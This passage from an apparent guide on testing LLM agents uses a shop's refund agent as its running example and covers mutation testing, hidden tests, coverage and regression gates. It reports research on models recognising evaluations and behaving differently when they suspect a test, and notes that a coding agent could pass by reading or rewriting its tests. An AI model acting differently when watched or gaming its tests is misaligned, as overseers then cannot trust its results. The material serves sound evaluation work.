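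### Repeated runs and varied inputs

If the refund agent passes test 3 in all 299 runs, the shop knows that the agent rarely mishandles a polite message about a broken kettle that costs $200.01. The shop knows much less about how the agent handles an angry message, a message in Spanish, or an order with two partial deliveries.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would be a little easier or harder. Their variances add up to the total variance, and repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

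Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of customers' messages and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, so its overall pass rate is 90%. The shop can afford 200 runs. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, depends heavily on how the shop divides them:

| Different messages | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10.2 points |
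| 20 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |

With a single message, the shop would measure either about 100% or about 80%, and the results wouldn't show that the true figure was 90%. A new message is always at least as useful as another run of an old one for estimating the overall pass rate. The messages also have to resemble what customers send. Two hundred variations of the message about the kettle would count as 200 messages in the formula but leave out most of the shop's business.

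Repeats are useful when the shop has run out of realistic messages, because they reduce the remaining prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when comparing models on the same questions, so averaging several runs made smaller differences detectable. Comparing two versions input by input also removes some of the data noise. Repeats also help with cases that matter in themselves. For example, the shop needs to know how the agent behaves at exactly $200.01, whatever the average customer spends.

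Repeated runs also help explain failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times and sorts the tasks by whether the agent solves them always, sometimes or never. If the refund agent fails on a message every time, the prompt may lack a rule or the test may be wrong. If it fails one run in five, the prompt may contain an ambiguous sentence.

The shop could therefore run 200 varied messages once each to measure the pass rate, then run each failed message ten more times to find out why it failed. The extra runs should not count toward the pass rate. The shop chose those messages because they had failed, so adding the extra runs would understate the agent's pass rate, while replacing the original failures with later passes would overstate it.

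## Checking that the tests catch faults

A refund agent that passes all eight of its tests may be following its rules, or the tests may be unable to detect a breach. Running the tests more times won't show which is true, because a test that doesn't cover the identity check will pass even if the agent skips it every time. Passing results can also mislead when someone has edited the prompt until every test passes, because the prompt may then handle those eight messages and few others.

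A team can look for weak tests by deliberately putting a fault into a prompt and seeing whether any test fails. It can also hide some tests from whoever edits the prompt, then run them to check whether the prompt passes only the tests the editor saw.

### Faulty prompts for the refund agent

Programmers have long checked their tests with mutation testing. They make one small change to a program, such as turning "greater than" into "greater than or equal to", and run the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. For an agent, the tester can alter the prompt, the tools, the model or the context, which are the four targets Bhardwaj lists for AgentAssay.

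Suppose the shop deletes the identity rule from the refund agent's prompt. It first has to confirm that the deletion changed the agent's behaviour, because the agent may keep checking identity if the tool's description also requires it. Rehan uses an activation probe for this, a separate case used only to trigger the fault. The shop could request a refund for a $60 blender and see whether the agent issues it without checking identity first. If the agent still checks, the shop has to change the tool's description too, or discard the mutant.

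The mutant skips the check, so tests 1, 2 and 3 fail because they require it. Test 4 also fails, because the customer should fail the check and be denied, but the mutant hands the $230 case to a person. Tests 5 to 8 pass. Test 8 passes even though the shop listed it against rule A, because it only compares a polite message with an angry one, and the mutant skips the check for both.

Deleting a whole rule is a crude fault, though. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes giving a language model a program's tests and having it write a subtle bug that exposes their weaknesses. Writing such bugs by hand for the refund agent reveals two serious gaps in its tests.

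| Change to the prompt | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the identity rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Change "above $200" to "$200 or more" | 2 |
| Raise the limit to $2,000 | 3 |
| Skip the identity check for orders under $50 | None |
| Check identity, but pay refunds of up to $200 even if the check fails | None |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The tests miss the mutant that skips the check on small orders because every test that depends on the check involves an order of at least $199.99. They miss the mutant that ignores failed checks because the only test customer who fails a check asks for $230. In production, that mutant would pay an impostor who asked for $40.

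Both gaps are easy to close. The shop can assert in every test that no refund request comes before a successful identity check, which detects the mutant that skips the check for small orders. It also needs a ninth test, in which a customer with a $40 order fails the check and the agent must deny the refund. With both changes, the score is 5 out of 5, but it covers only these five faults.

Some mutants break a rule only occasionally. If a mutant skips the check in 30% of runs, one run of test 1 will probably pass, but ten runs have a 97% chance of including a failure. The shop should run the original prompt the same number of times, to check that it doesn't fail at a similar rate.

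### Test-Driven AI Agent Definition

Rehan's Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD) automates this process and adds hidden tests. A coding agent edits a prompt until its tests pass. Rehan calls this compiling the prompt, by analogy with turning source code into a program.

The process starts from a specification in YAML, a text format for structured data. It contains:

- the tools, including how they can fail and any required order of use;
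- the policies, ranked by priority;
- a decision tree, with a required action for each branch;
- the fields of the structured reply that the agent must give on every turn;
- examples that settle vague terms;
- a catalogue of faults that the tests must detect, such as skipping authorization.

The examples prevent contradictory tests. Without them, one test might require a data-analysis agent to ask what "top customers" means while another requires it to answer immediately, and no prompt could pass both.

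TDAD then divides the work among four roles.

| Role | Task | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| TestSmith | Writes tests from the specification | Must be able to cite a clause for every expected result |
| PromptSmith | Edits the prompt and tool descriptions | Sees only the visible tests |
| Built Agent | Runs the finished prompt | Must end each turn with a structured reply that code can check |
| MutationSmith | Writes faulty versions of the finished prompt | Never sees any tests |

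PromptSmith works in a loop:

1. Run all the visible tests, and stop if they pass.
2. Group the failures by cause, such as a missing identity check.
3. Make the smallest edit that addresses the largest group.
4. Start again, for up to six rounds in Rehan's experiments.

To save time, PromptSmith reruns only the failing tests when there are fewer than ten, making up to eight attempts. It can also edit tool descriptions. In Rehan's example, a tool's description is only "Verify user identity", and PromptSmith adds instructions to call the tool before any change to an account and to refuse if the check fails.

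TestSmith hides between 30% and 60% of the tests. The hidden tests reword customers' messages, try boundary values such as an order exactly at the refund limit, or check metamorphic relations. PromptSmith runs in an isolated environment that doesn't contain the hidden tests, and it can't edit the visible ones. Otherwise, a coding agent could pass by reading or rewriting the tests.

The share of hidden tests that the finished agent passes shows how well the prompt handles cases it was not tuned on:

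hidden pass rate = hidden tests passed / all hidden tests

MutationSmith then takes one fault at a time from the catalogue and writes a plausible prompt that contains it. It has five attempts to satisfy the activation probe, after which TDAD discards the mutant. The remaining mutants go through the visible tests:

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one visible test / mutants that satisfied their probe

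When the specification changes, PromptSmith starts from the version 1 prompt and sees only the visible tests for version 2. TDAD has held back the version 1 tests for behaviour that should stay the same, and it runs them on the finished version 2 agent:

regression score = held-back version 1 tests passed / all held-back version 1 tests

For example, if the shop adds a rule about gift cards, this score would show whether the new prompt still denies refunds to customers who fail the identity check.

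### Results of the 24 trials

Rehan tried TDAD on four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each agent had two versions of its specification, and Rehan ran TDAD three times on each version.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the prompt compiled | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Average hidden pass rate | 97% | 78% |
| Average mutation score | 96% | 100% |
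| Average regression score | Not applicable | 97% |
| Average cost | $2.32 | $2.81 |

All the averages leave out trials that didn't compile. Most of the failed trials with surviving logs came close to compiling, passing about 95% to 98% of the visible tests. In two of the five failed version 2 trials, TestSmith had written conflicting tests. In the other three, PromptSmith ran out of rounds. In some cases, fixing one test kept breaking another.

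The hidden tests were useful for version 2. The prompts that compiled had passed all their visible tests but failed an average of 22% of the hidden ones. One customer-support prompt passed only 51% of the hidden tests. Some of the hidden tests may themselves have been wrong, given TestSmith's conflicts elsewhere.

The 97% for version 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, so if it misread a clause, it could put the same mistake into the visible tests, the hidden tests and the prompt, and the prompt would still pass. Many hidden tests were also close variants of visible ones. Passing those shows that the prompt can handle reworded requests, but not the full range of what customers send.

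Two kinds of fault escaped the version 1 tests. A mutant that let the data-analysis agent invent numbers survived in one of three trials, and one that let the incident agent skip its instruction manual survived in both trials that compiled. The version 2 tests detected both faults. About 13% of the planned faults never satisfied their probes and didn't count towards the score, and Rehan acknowledges that some of these may have been real blind spots.

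Chance may have raised the mutation scores too. A mutant counted as detected if a single visible test failed, and the customer-support agent typically had 47 visible tests. If each test fails by accident 1% of the time, there is a 38% chance that at least one will fail on a given mutant, even if none of them can detect its fault. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times in production but didn't do this in the experiments.

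Rehan also didn't test the safeguards separately or compare TDAD with other ways of improving prompts, so the results can't show how much hidden tests or mutation testing contributed. Still, the shop could easily try the process on its refund agent, since each version costs two or three dollars and takes 30 to 60 minutes.

If a hidden test fails in production, Rehan makes it visible and recompiles the prompt. The shop would then need to replace the hidden test, or it would eventually have none left.

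### Coverage

A mutation score depends on which faults the tester thought of. Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of items on a list, such as the lines of a program, that the tests exercise.

Line coverage is a poor guide to whether tests catch faults, even for the code around the model. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on software written by agents, cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness once suite size is held constant. Results from Xiong and colleagues fit this. The tests for three agent systems, Aider, OpenHands and OpenClaw, ran 54%, 55% and 57% of the lines that depend on the model's output, but detected 35%, 42% and 53% of the introduced faults.

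Line coverage also can't reveal missing code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and should return −1 if n is greater than m. If the programmer forgets this case, two ordinary tests can still run every line, so adding the test that exposes the mistake doesn't increase coverage.

Tambon and colleagues instead measure the share of a prompt's requirements that the tests cover. To check whether a test covers a requirement, they increase a language model's attention to that requirement and see whether the model becomes more confident that the test follows from the prompt. Tests written to raise this measure found 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to raise code coverage. The study's prompts asked a model to write programs,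 though, and didn't govern agents.

The shop's table of tests is already a simple version of this measure, and it shows which rules, such as H, have no tests. But the table lists four tests for rule A, and the mutant that skipped small orders passed all four.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) propose in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* that tests of multi-agent systems cover the agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools each agent must not use, and the handoffs. A forbidden tool counts as covered only if a test tries to get the agent to use it, for example by asking the shop's router to issue a refund itself, and the trace shows a refusal, a blocked call or similar evidence. In ten systems, their tests provoked forbidden calls for 23 of 248 combinations of agent and tool. They also warn that full coverage doesn't guarantee correct or safe behaviour.

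In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) introduced 1,084 faults into multi-agent systems and compared a full-coverage test suite with three smaller ones. One imitated a developer's quick checks, another a random sample of tests, and the third a typical task benchmark.

| Type of fault | Detected by the smaller suites |
|---|---|
| All types | 49% to 72% |
| An agent can use a forbidden tool | 40% to 56% |
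| An agent loses its instructions | 27% to 38% |

The full suite detected 100% of the faults, but only because the study left out those the suite couldn't detect. The researchers chose the smaller suites themselves, and the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so the percentages may not apply to a current system. But newer models don't remove the cause of the low detection rate for forbidden tools. An ordinary request gives an agent no reason to use a forbidden tool, so most tests don't show whether it can.

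The study counted a fault as detected if the agent behaved differently in at least two of three runs of a test. That is a poor rule for identity checks, because a mutant that skips the check 30% of the time would have only a 22% chance of being detected on each test.

According to Huo and colleagues, agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is good enough. Teams choose their own edge cases, trace samples and acceptable failure rates. A better measure would have to include tool use, memory, delegation and effects on outside systems, and allow for variation between runs. No such list can include every conversation a customer might start, so the shop should use coverage to find untested rules, not to decide when to release.

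### Tests written by AI

A language model writes all of TDAD's tests, and coding agents now write many tests for ordinary software too. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares Python test files written by coding agents and by people, using AIDev, a dataset of proposed code changes from public projects. The study had 179,732 files from agents and 24,941 from people. The figures for agents below come from a random sample of 24,941 of the agents' files.

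| | People | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions that check something specific | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Use of zero as an input | 11.2% | 27.7% |
| Use of a missing value as an input | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| Average signs of possible instability per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Agents appear better at trying edge cases and slightly worse at writing stable tests. But these results come from static analysis, in which a program searched the test code for patterns without running it. Any use of random numbers or files could count as a sign of instability, even though some sound tests need them. The paper describes a plan to run samples of suspicious tests 100 times each, but gives no results.

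The search also couldn't detect the plain assertions that many Python developers write with pytest, and Jhanglani and colleagues concede that this invalidates the direct comparison of assertions. They report that neither group ever tested a negative number, but Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the single value −1 would never find it.

The study therefore gives some evidence that coding agents try standard edge cases more often, but almost no evidence about which group's tests catch more faults. Rehan found that TestSmith avoided writing hostile or profane messages, even for tests of how an agent handles abuse, so the shop should probably write the angry customers' messages itself.

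It can use mutants to filter the rest, accepting an AI-written test only if the current agent passes it reliably and at least one mutant fails it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes a similar filter in Meta's TestGen-LLM tool, which keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. Mutants seem a better criterion than coverage for the refund agent, because they represent the mistakes that would cost the shop money.

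### Models that recognise a test

A good test can still mislead if the agent recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave transcripts of tests and real use to 12 models and asked which were which. The chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models in each commercial family did better. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model may not consider the question unless asked.

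Newer models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words, so a tester can't rule out awareness by reading the model's reasoning.

Evidence is mixed on how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. In the robot-control tasks of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the more obviously artificial tasks may also have been easier to handle safely. In one run, the model considered that the "correct" response to the test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and did it.

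Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested also disagree. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful actions became more likely in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Both results could be right, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

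Most of this research concerns safety tests, so the effect on a routine refund is uncertain. The shop can reduce the risk by basing some tests on its recordings of real conversations, which look less artificial than a tidy message about a broken kettle.

The shop should also search its production traces for refunds without an identity check. If the agent never skips the check in 299 test runs but skips it for 2% of real customers, the tests are missing something. The agent may be recognising the tests, or customers may be writing messages that the shop didn't foresee. Either way, the shop can turn the conversations that went wrong into new tests.

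## Running regression tests after a change

Once the shop has tests that catch faults, it has to decide when to rerun them and which differences should stop a release.

### What should trigger a run

| Change | Example at the shop | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A developer shortens the identity rule | Version control |
| Tool description | The refund tool's description no longer mentions the limit | Version control |
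| Model or its settings | The shop moves to a newer model | Version control |
| Retrieval data | Someone updates the returns policy that the agent looks up | A log of changes to the documents |
| Neighbouring agent | The order checker starts listing delivery fees separately | Version control, if edits to one agent also trigger the next agent's tests |
| Silent provider update | The shop changes nothing | A scheduled run |

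Kohl and colleagues recommend testing after any change to an agent's components, including its knowledge base. Silent updates need a different approach because developers make no edit that could trigger the tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into outputs, even though developers had not changed how they called the model.

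*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) measured how common such changes are. Every hour for over four months, a program sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models and asked each for one token in reply, along with the probabilities it gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from hour to hour, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that the provider has changed something.

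The program found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The check would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large gateway returned the probabilities it needs. The check also can't show whether the agent got worse, so an alarm should start the shop's own tests. The shop has to run some of those tests every day on endpoints where the check isn't available.

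### What to record

A baseline is the stored results of the accepted version, with everything needed to run that version again. For the refund agent, the shop should keep:

- the prompt, the tool descriptions and the version of the surrounding code;
- the model's exact name, its settings and the time of each run;
- the documents the agent could look up, and the mocked replies;
- the test inputs, the assertions, and any judge model with its instructions;
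- the trace and verdict of every run.

The exact model name matters because some names refer to different models over time. In 2023, "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from one dated model to another, while "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613" referred only to the June model. Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its website, which showed no version numbers, so they could record only the visible name and the time.

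A team may be unable to rerun the old version even with a complete record of it, because providers retire models. The team should therefore save traces from several runs of each input while the accepted version is still available. If the judge model later changes, the new judge can grade these traces too, so that lower scores from a stricter judge aren't mistaken for a decline in the agent.

### Comparing results input by input

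Suppose the shop runs 100 inputs once on each version, and 90 pass both times. The pass rate hasn't moved, but the individual results may have:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted version passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **Accepted version fails** | 8 | 2 |

Eight inputs appear to have broken while eight others were fixed. These may be real changes, or they may be chance. If every input passes 90% of the time on both versions, the expected number of apparent breaks is

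100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9

with nine apparent fixes as well. Two identical versions could easily produce this table.

To find out, the shop can run each of the 16 changed inputs ten more times on both versions and judge by only the new runs.

| Input | Accepted version | New version | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order with two partial deliveries | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Real break |
| Angry message in Spanish | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Random variation |
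| Order with a discount code | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Unclear, so run more |

If the versions were equally good on the discount-code order, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 15% of the time. The reruns can also miss breaks, because an input whose pass rate fell from 100% to 50% has an even chance of passing its one original run and never reaching the list. Inputs that test important rules therefore need repeated runs from the start.

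To check for an overall decline, the shop can compare the number of breaks with the number of fixes. If the change had no effect, each input whose result differs is equally likely to be a break or a fix. With 16 such inputs, 12 or more would be breaks only about 4% of the time. Eight breaks and eight fixes give no sign of an overall decline, but some of the breaks could still be real regressions.

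Sorting the inputs into groups often shows more than either count:

| Group | Inputs | Passed before | Passed after | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 60 | 52 | 60 | 0 | 8 |
| Partial deliveries | 20 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Refunds above $200 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Here the new version is better at ordinary refunds and much worse at partial deliveries. If eight breaks fell at random among the 90 inputs that used to pass, the chance of all eight being partial deliveries would be about one in a million. The shop should choose its groups before it sees the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks alarming.

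All of this requires a verdict on each output. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure that doesn't, the share of requests for which two versions choose a different kind of outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

For the refund agent, g(x) would be a refund, a denial or a handover to a person. The shop can calculate D on last week's messages without working out the right answer to any of them, then read the messages whose outcomes changed. A change may be an improvement. Some changes will be random, so the shop should first measure how often the accepted version gives different outcomes for the same message. D can't detect a refund of the wrong amount, because the outcome is still a refund.

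### The toxicity case

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed how averages hide regressions when a model changes. They used five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. They wrote four prompts, ranging from a short instruction to a detailed description of toxicity, and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update.

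That gave 80 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%). The comparisons overlap because each model appears in several, so one weak model can account for many of the drops. Gains in accuracy also hid new errors. One update raised the detailed prompt's accuracy on online comments by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

The regressions were also concentrated in toxic texts, which made up 42.5% of the GitHub discussions but 90% of the regressions. A moderator who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed that a new model was letting more abuse through. In 63.8% of regressions, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs, even at a setting that allows random variation, so most were not borderline cases.

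The best prompt also changed. For online comments, the detailed prompt was the most accurate with the first four models, but then fell 8.7 points behind a prompt with two worked examples. An update from one version of gpt-3.5-turbo to the next lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt and raised it by about four points with the prompt that included examples. Developers who used the model's undated name received this update automatically.

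In these updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues concluded that regression testing had to change, because that is too many to treat each one as a bug and overall accuracy is too coarse to show where the problems are. They proposed testing groups of inputs and failing a test only when a group's score changes by more than a set threshold. They also wanted developers to track prompt and model versions together, and researchers to find statistical tests suited to varying outputs.

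The models are long obsolete, but the argument for groups doesn't depend on how good they were. Grouping suits labelling, where everyone expects some mistakes, better than it suits the identity check, where one unverified refund is a failure however well the rest of its group did.

### RETAIN and later work

*RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for developers who have to move a prompt to another model. It shows the two models' outputs side by side and can hide pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Users can define their own groups of inputs. Given a goal the user states, a language model also describes how the two sets of outputs differ, and the user can turn a description into a new automatic check.

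Twelve people with prompt-writing experience tried RETAIN. In the first task, they had 15 minutes to find types of error that the researchers had planted in a set of outputs, once with Excel and once with RETAIN. In the second, they adapted a prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 8B, with one group using RETAIN and the other using an ordinary programming notebook.

| | Manual method | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|
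| Errors found | 86 | 165 |
| Average edits to the prompt | 2.6 | 4.55 |
| Final BERTScore | 0.625 | 0.704 |

BERTScore measures how similar a text's meaning is to that of a reference text, so a higher score doesn't show that the new prompt obeys more rules. With so few people in each group, differences in skill could also explain part of the gap. The result for errors is more convincing because the same people used both methods. However, in a separate test on artificial data, the tool highlighted only 38% of the outputs that contained a given error, so a user who read only the highlighted outputs would miss most of the faulty ones.

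RETAIN helps a person see differences but does not determine which ones should stop a release. To decide that, Chishti and colleagues set a separate threshold for each category of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, complex database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every JSON output must have the right format, and no output may fail a security check.

The researchers tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database functions stayed stable, but tasks with structured output did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt specified Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. They suspect a silent update, but with so few runs, random variation is just as plausible. They acknowledge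 choosing their thresholds by intuition.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay provides some of the missing statistical methods, but Huo and colleagues still see no comprehensive way to manage random variation across an agent's prompts, models, tools and memory.

### Running only some of the tests

Running every test can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running the shop's 500 tasks once would cost $2,500 to $7,500. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen strategies for choosing a subset of tasks. They used ten public benchmarks, with published results from 12 to 101 agents on each. None of the strategies required running the agent first.

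They judged each strategy on two objectives: how closely the subset's pass rate matched the pass rate on the full benchmark, and how many failures the subset contained. Two strategies illustrate the difference:

- Category Partition sorts tasks by features such as type, length and whether they contain an error message, then takes one from each category in turn.
- The factor-based judge asks a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty from 1 to 4, then takes the hardest tasks first.

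These are the median results on SWE-bench Verified when each strategy chose 100 of the 500 tasks:

| | Error in estimated pass rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| Category Partition | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 |
| Factor-based judge | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 |

For the agent GPT-5.2 Codex, Category Partition cut the cost from $225 to $47 and estimated the pass rate to within 0.8 points. Choosing tasks with the judge found nearly twice as many failures as choosing them at random, but a subset of hard tasks costs more to run and greatly understates an agent's pass rate.

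No strategy was best at both objectives or on every benchmark. Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming-contest problems it was off by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. Most strategies did poorly on small benchmarks. On the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, where a fifth is only ten tasks, random choice was off by 10.8 points.

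The study measured one agent at a time and never compared an old version with a new one. A task that both versions fail adds to the count of failures found, but it can't reveal a regression. For regression testing, the shop should pick difficult inputs that the accepted version passes. It should add some easy ones, since most of the regressions in the toxicity study involved labels the model gave consistently.

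### A schedule for the refund agent

The two objectives suggest running different subsets of the tests. A developer who has just edited a prompt wants to find failures quickly. A daily check for silent updates has to track the pass rate, so it needs a representative sample.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every edit to the agent or a neighbour | The tests of mandatory rules, past failures, and about 100 mostly difficult inputs that the accepted version passes |
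| Every day | About 100 inputs spread across all groups, the same ones each time, plus the identity tests |
| Before a release or a change of model | All 500 tasks, repeated runs of the mandatory tests, and a fresh set of recent customer messages |

Testing with fresh messages follows *RADE*, which pairs a permanent regression set with a new one to reveal problems the old inputs no longer represent. AWS suggests going further with shadow tests, in which a new version handles copies of live requests but customers never see its answers. In such a test, the shop would have to mock the refund tool, or both versions could refund the customer.

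AWS also recommends running the full suite on every change. For a cheap agent, this is better than choosing a subset. At the three cents per run in Bhardwaj's experiments, running all 500 tasks would cost $15. The schedule above makes sense when each run costs dollars or when runs take longer than developers can wait.

### Gate rules

Before a release, the shop could apply these rules:

| What the tests check | Requirement |
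|---|---|
| Identity check and other mandatory rules (A to G) | No breach in any run |
| Ordinary refund requests | Pass rate no more than 3 points below the accepted version's |
| Each group of inputs | Any drop of 10 points or more leads to reruns, and a confirmed break blocks the release |
| One-sentence reason (H) | Pass rate no more than 10 points below, unless a person approves the drop |

The margins are judgements that the shop should revise with experience. The margin for ordinary requests, like AgentAssay's minimum drop, should be smaller than the drop the shop wants to catch. Groups need reruns because just two extra failures among 20 inputs produce a ten-point drop.

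A version that skips the identity check in any test run fails, even if later runs pass. If a new version skips the check once in 200 runs, a gate with 299 runs will block it about 78% of the time, which is what the shop wants. But the version already in use may be even worse, and blocking its replacement would leave the old version paying refunds. In that case, the shop should still block the new version and have a person handle all refunds until some version passes.

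It needs the same fallback for silent updates, since there is no release to block. If the daily identity tests fail, the agent should stop issuing refunds that day.

### Changing the baseline

Some differences are intended. When the shop changes a rule, someone has to replace the old results that depended on it, but the old tests for behaviour that should stay the same still apply, as in TDAD. The shop should also update the baseline when a reviewer prefers the new behaviour. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, an older Claude model filled in a JSON record from incomplete data, while several newer ones returned an empty record. Which behaviour is right depends on the application.

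Replacing the whole baseline after every release can let small losses add up unnoticed. If five releases each lose two points, all of them pass a three-point margin, but together they lower the pass rate from 90% to 80%. A fixed minimum pass rate, such as 88%, would prevent this. The shop should approve changes to the baseline one input at a time, and record who approved each change and why.

A baseline can also preserve old mistakes. Suppose the accepted refund agent wrongly skips some identity checks. If the baseline contains only that agent's outputs, a corrected version will appear to have regressed, and a developer may remove the checks again to fix the apparent regression. The baseline should therefore record whether each output meets the specification and mark known failures, so that corrections are not reported as regressions.

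Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect a new model to need about as much prompt work as a new application. A new model that does badly with the old prompt may therefore need a different prompt, so the team should compare the accepted model-prompt pair with the best new pair it can find.

### Chromium's prompt tests

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tests the prompts its developers use with coding agents. According to Chromium's *Prompt Evaluation*, each test has its own configuration file, which can set up file contents before the agent starts. Tags let a developer run only some of the tests. Chromium's *Eval Directory* describes tasks meant for automatic regression testing. Each task's record lists an owner to contact if the task stops working, the version of the code on which the agent succeeded, and the files the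 agent changed.

Chromium's change log also records changes to the model. The project began naming the model explicitly in its test settings, then switched it four times in roughly two months, ending with Gemini 3 Flash. Each switch has its own dated entry, so a developer who sees results change can check whether the model changed at the same time.

In the example configuration, a test runs ten times and needs at least five passes. An agent whose pass rate per run had fallen from 90% to 70% would still pass the test about 95% of the time. That threshold may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose work a developer will read, but it would be far too lenient for an agent that handles refunds.

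Chromium's *DevTools AI Evals Suite* is a separate set of tests for the AI assistant in Chrome's tools for web developers. It keeps the assistant's outputs in dated folders, and developers are instructed to send changes to the set for review. A judge model can score each output several times, and the program reports the mean and the spread. It combines the scores for different criteria, giving more weight to those marked "Critical". A serious failure lowers the overall score but doesn't automatically fail the output, so the refund agent's identity check would still need a separate pass/fail check.

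## Testing the handoffs between agents

All four of the shop's agents can pass their own tests and meet every gate while the pipeline still makes a wrong payment. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken coffee machine that cost $195 plus $10 for delivery. The order checker reports a total of $195 because its specification requires the price of the goods. The refund agent treats $195 as the full amount and pays it, since it is under the $200 limit. But the shop includes delivery in refunds, so the refund should have been $205 and a person should have approved it.

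Both agents did what their specifications require. The fault lies between them, and neither agent's own tests look there.

### Faults inside agents and between them

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the best-known list of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Its 14 failure modes are based on 150 traces from popular multi-agent frameworks. Human annotators who applied the definitions agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset has 1,642 traces.

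| Category in MAST | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task; disobeys its role; repeats steps; loses the conversation history; doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation; doesn't ask for clarification; drifts off the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Verification | Stops too early; skips a check or does only part of it; checks incorrectly |

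The agents ran on models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the frequencies in the study are out of date. The list is still a useful source of test ideas, though it has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. However, MAST distinguishes more finely between failures of coordination between agents.

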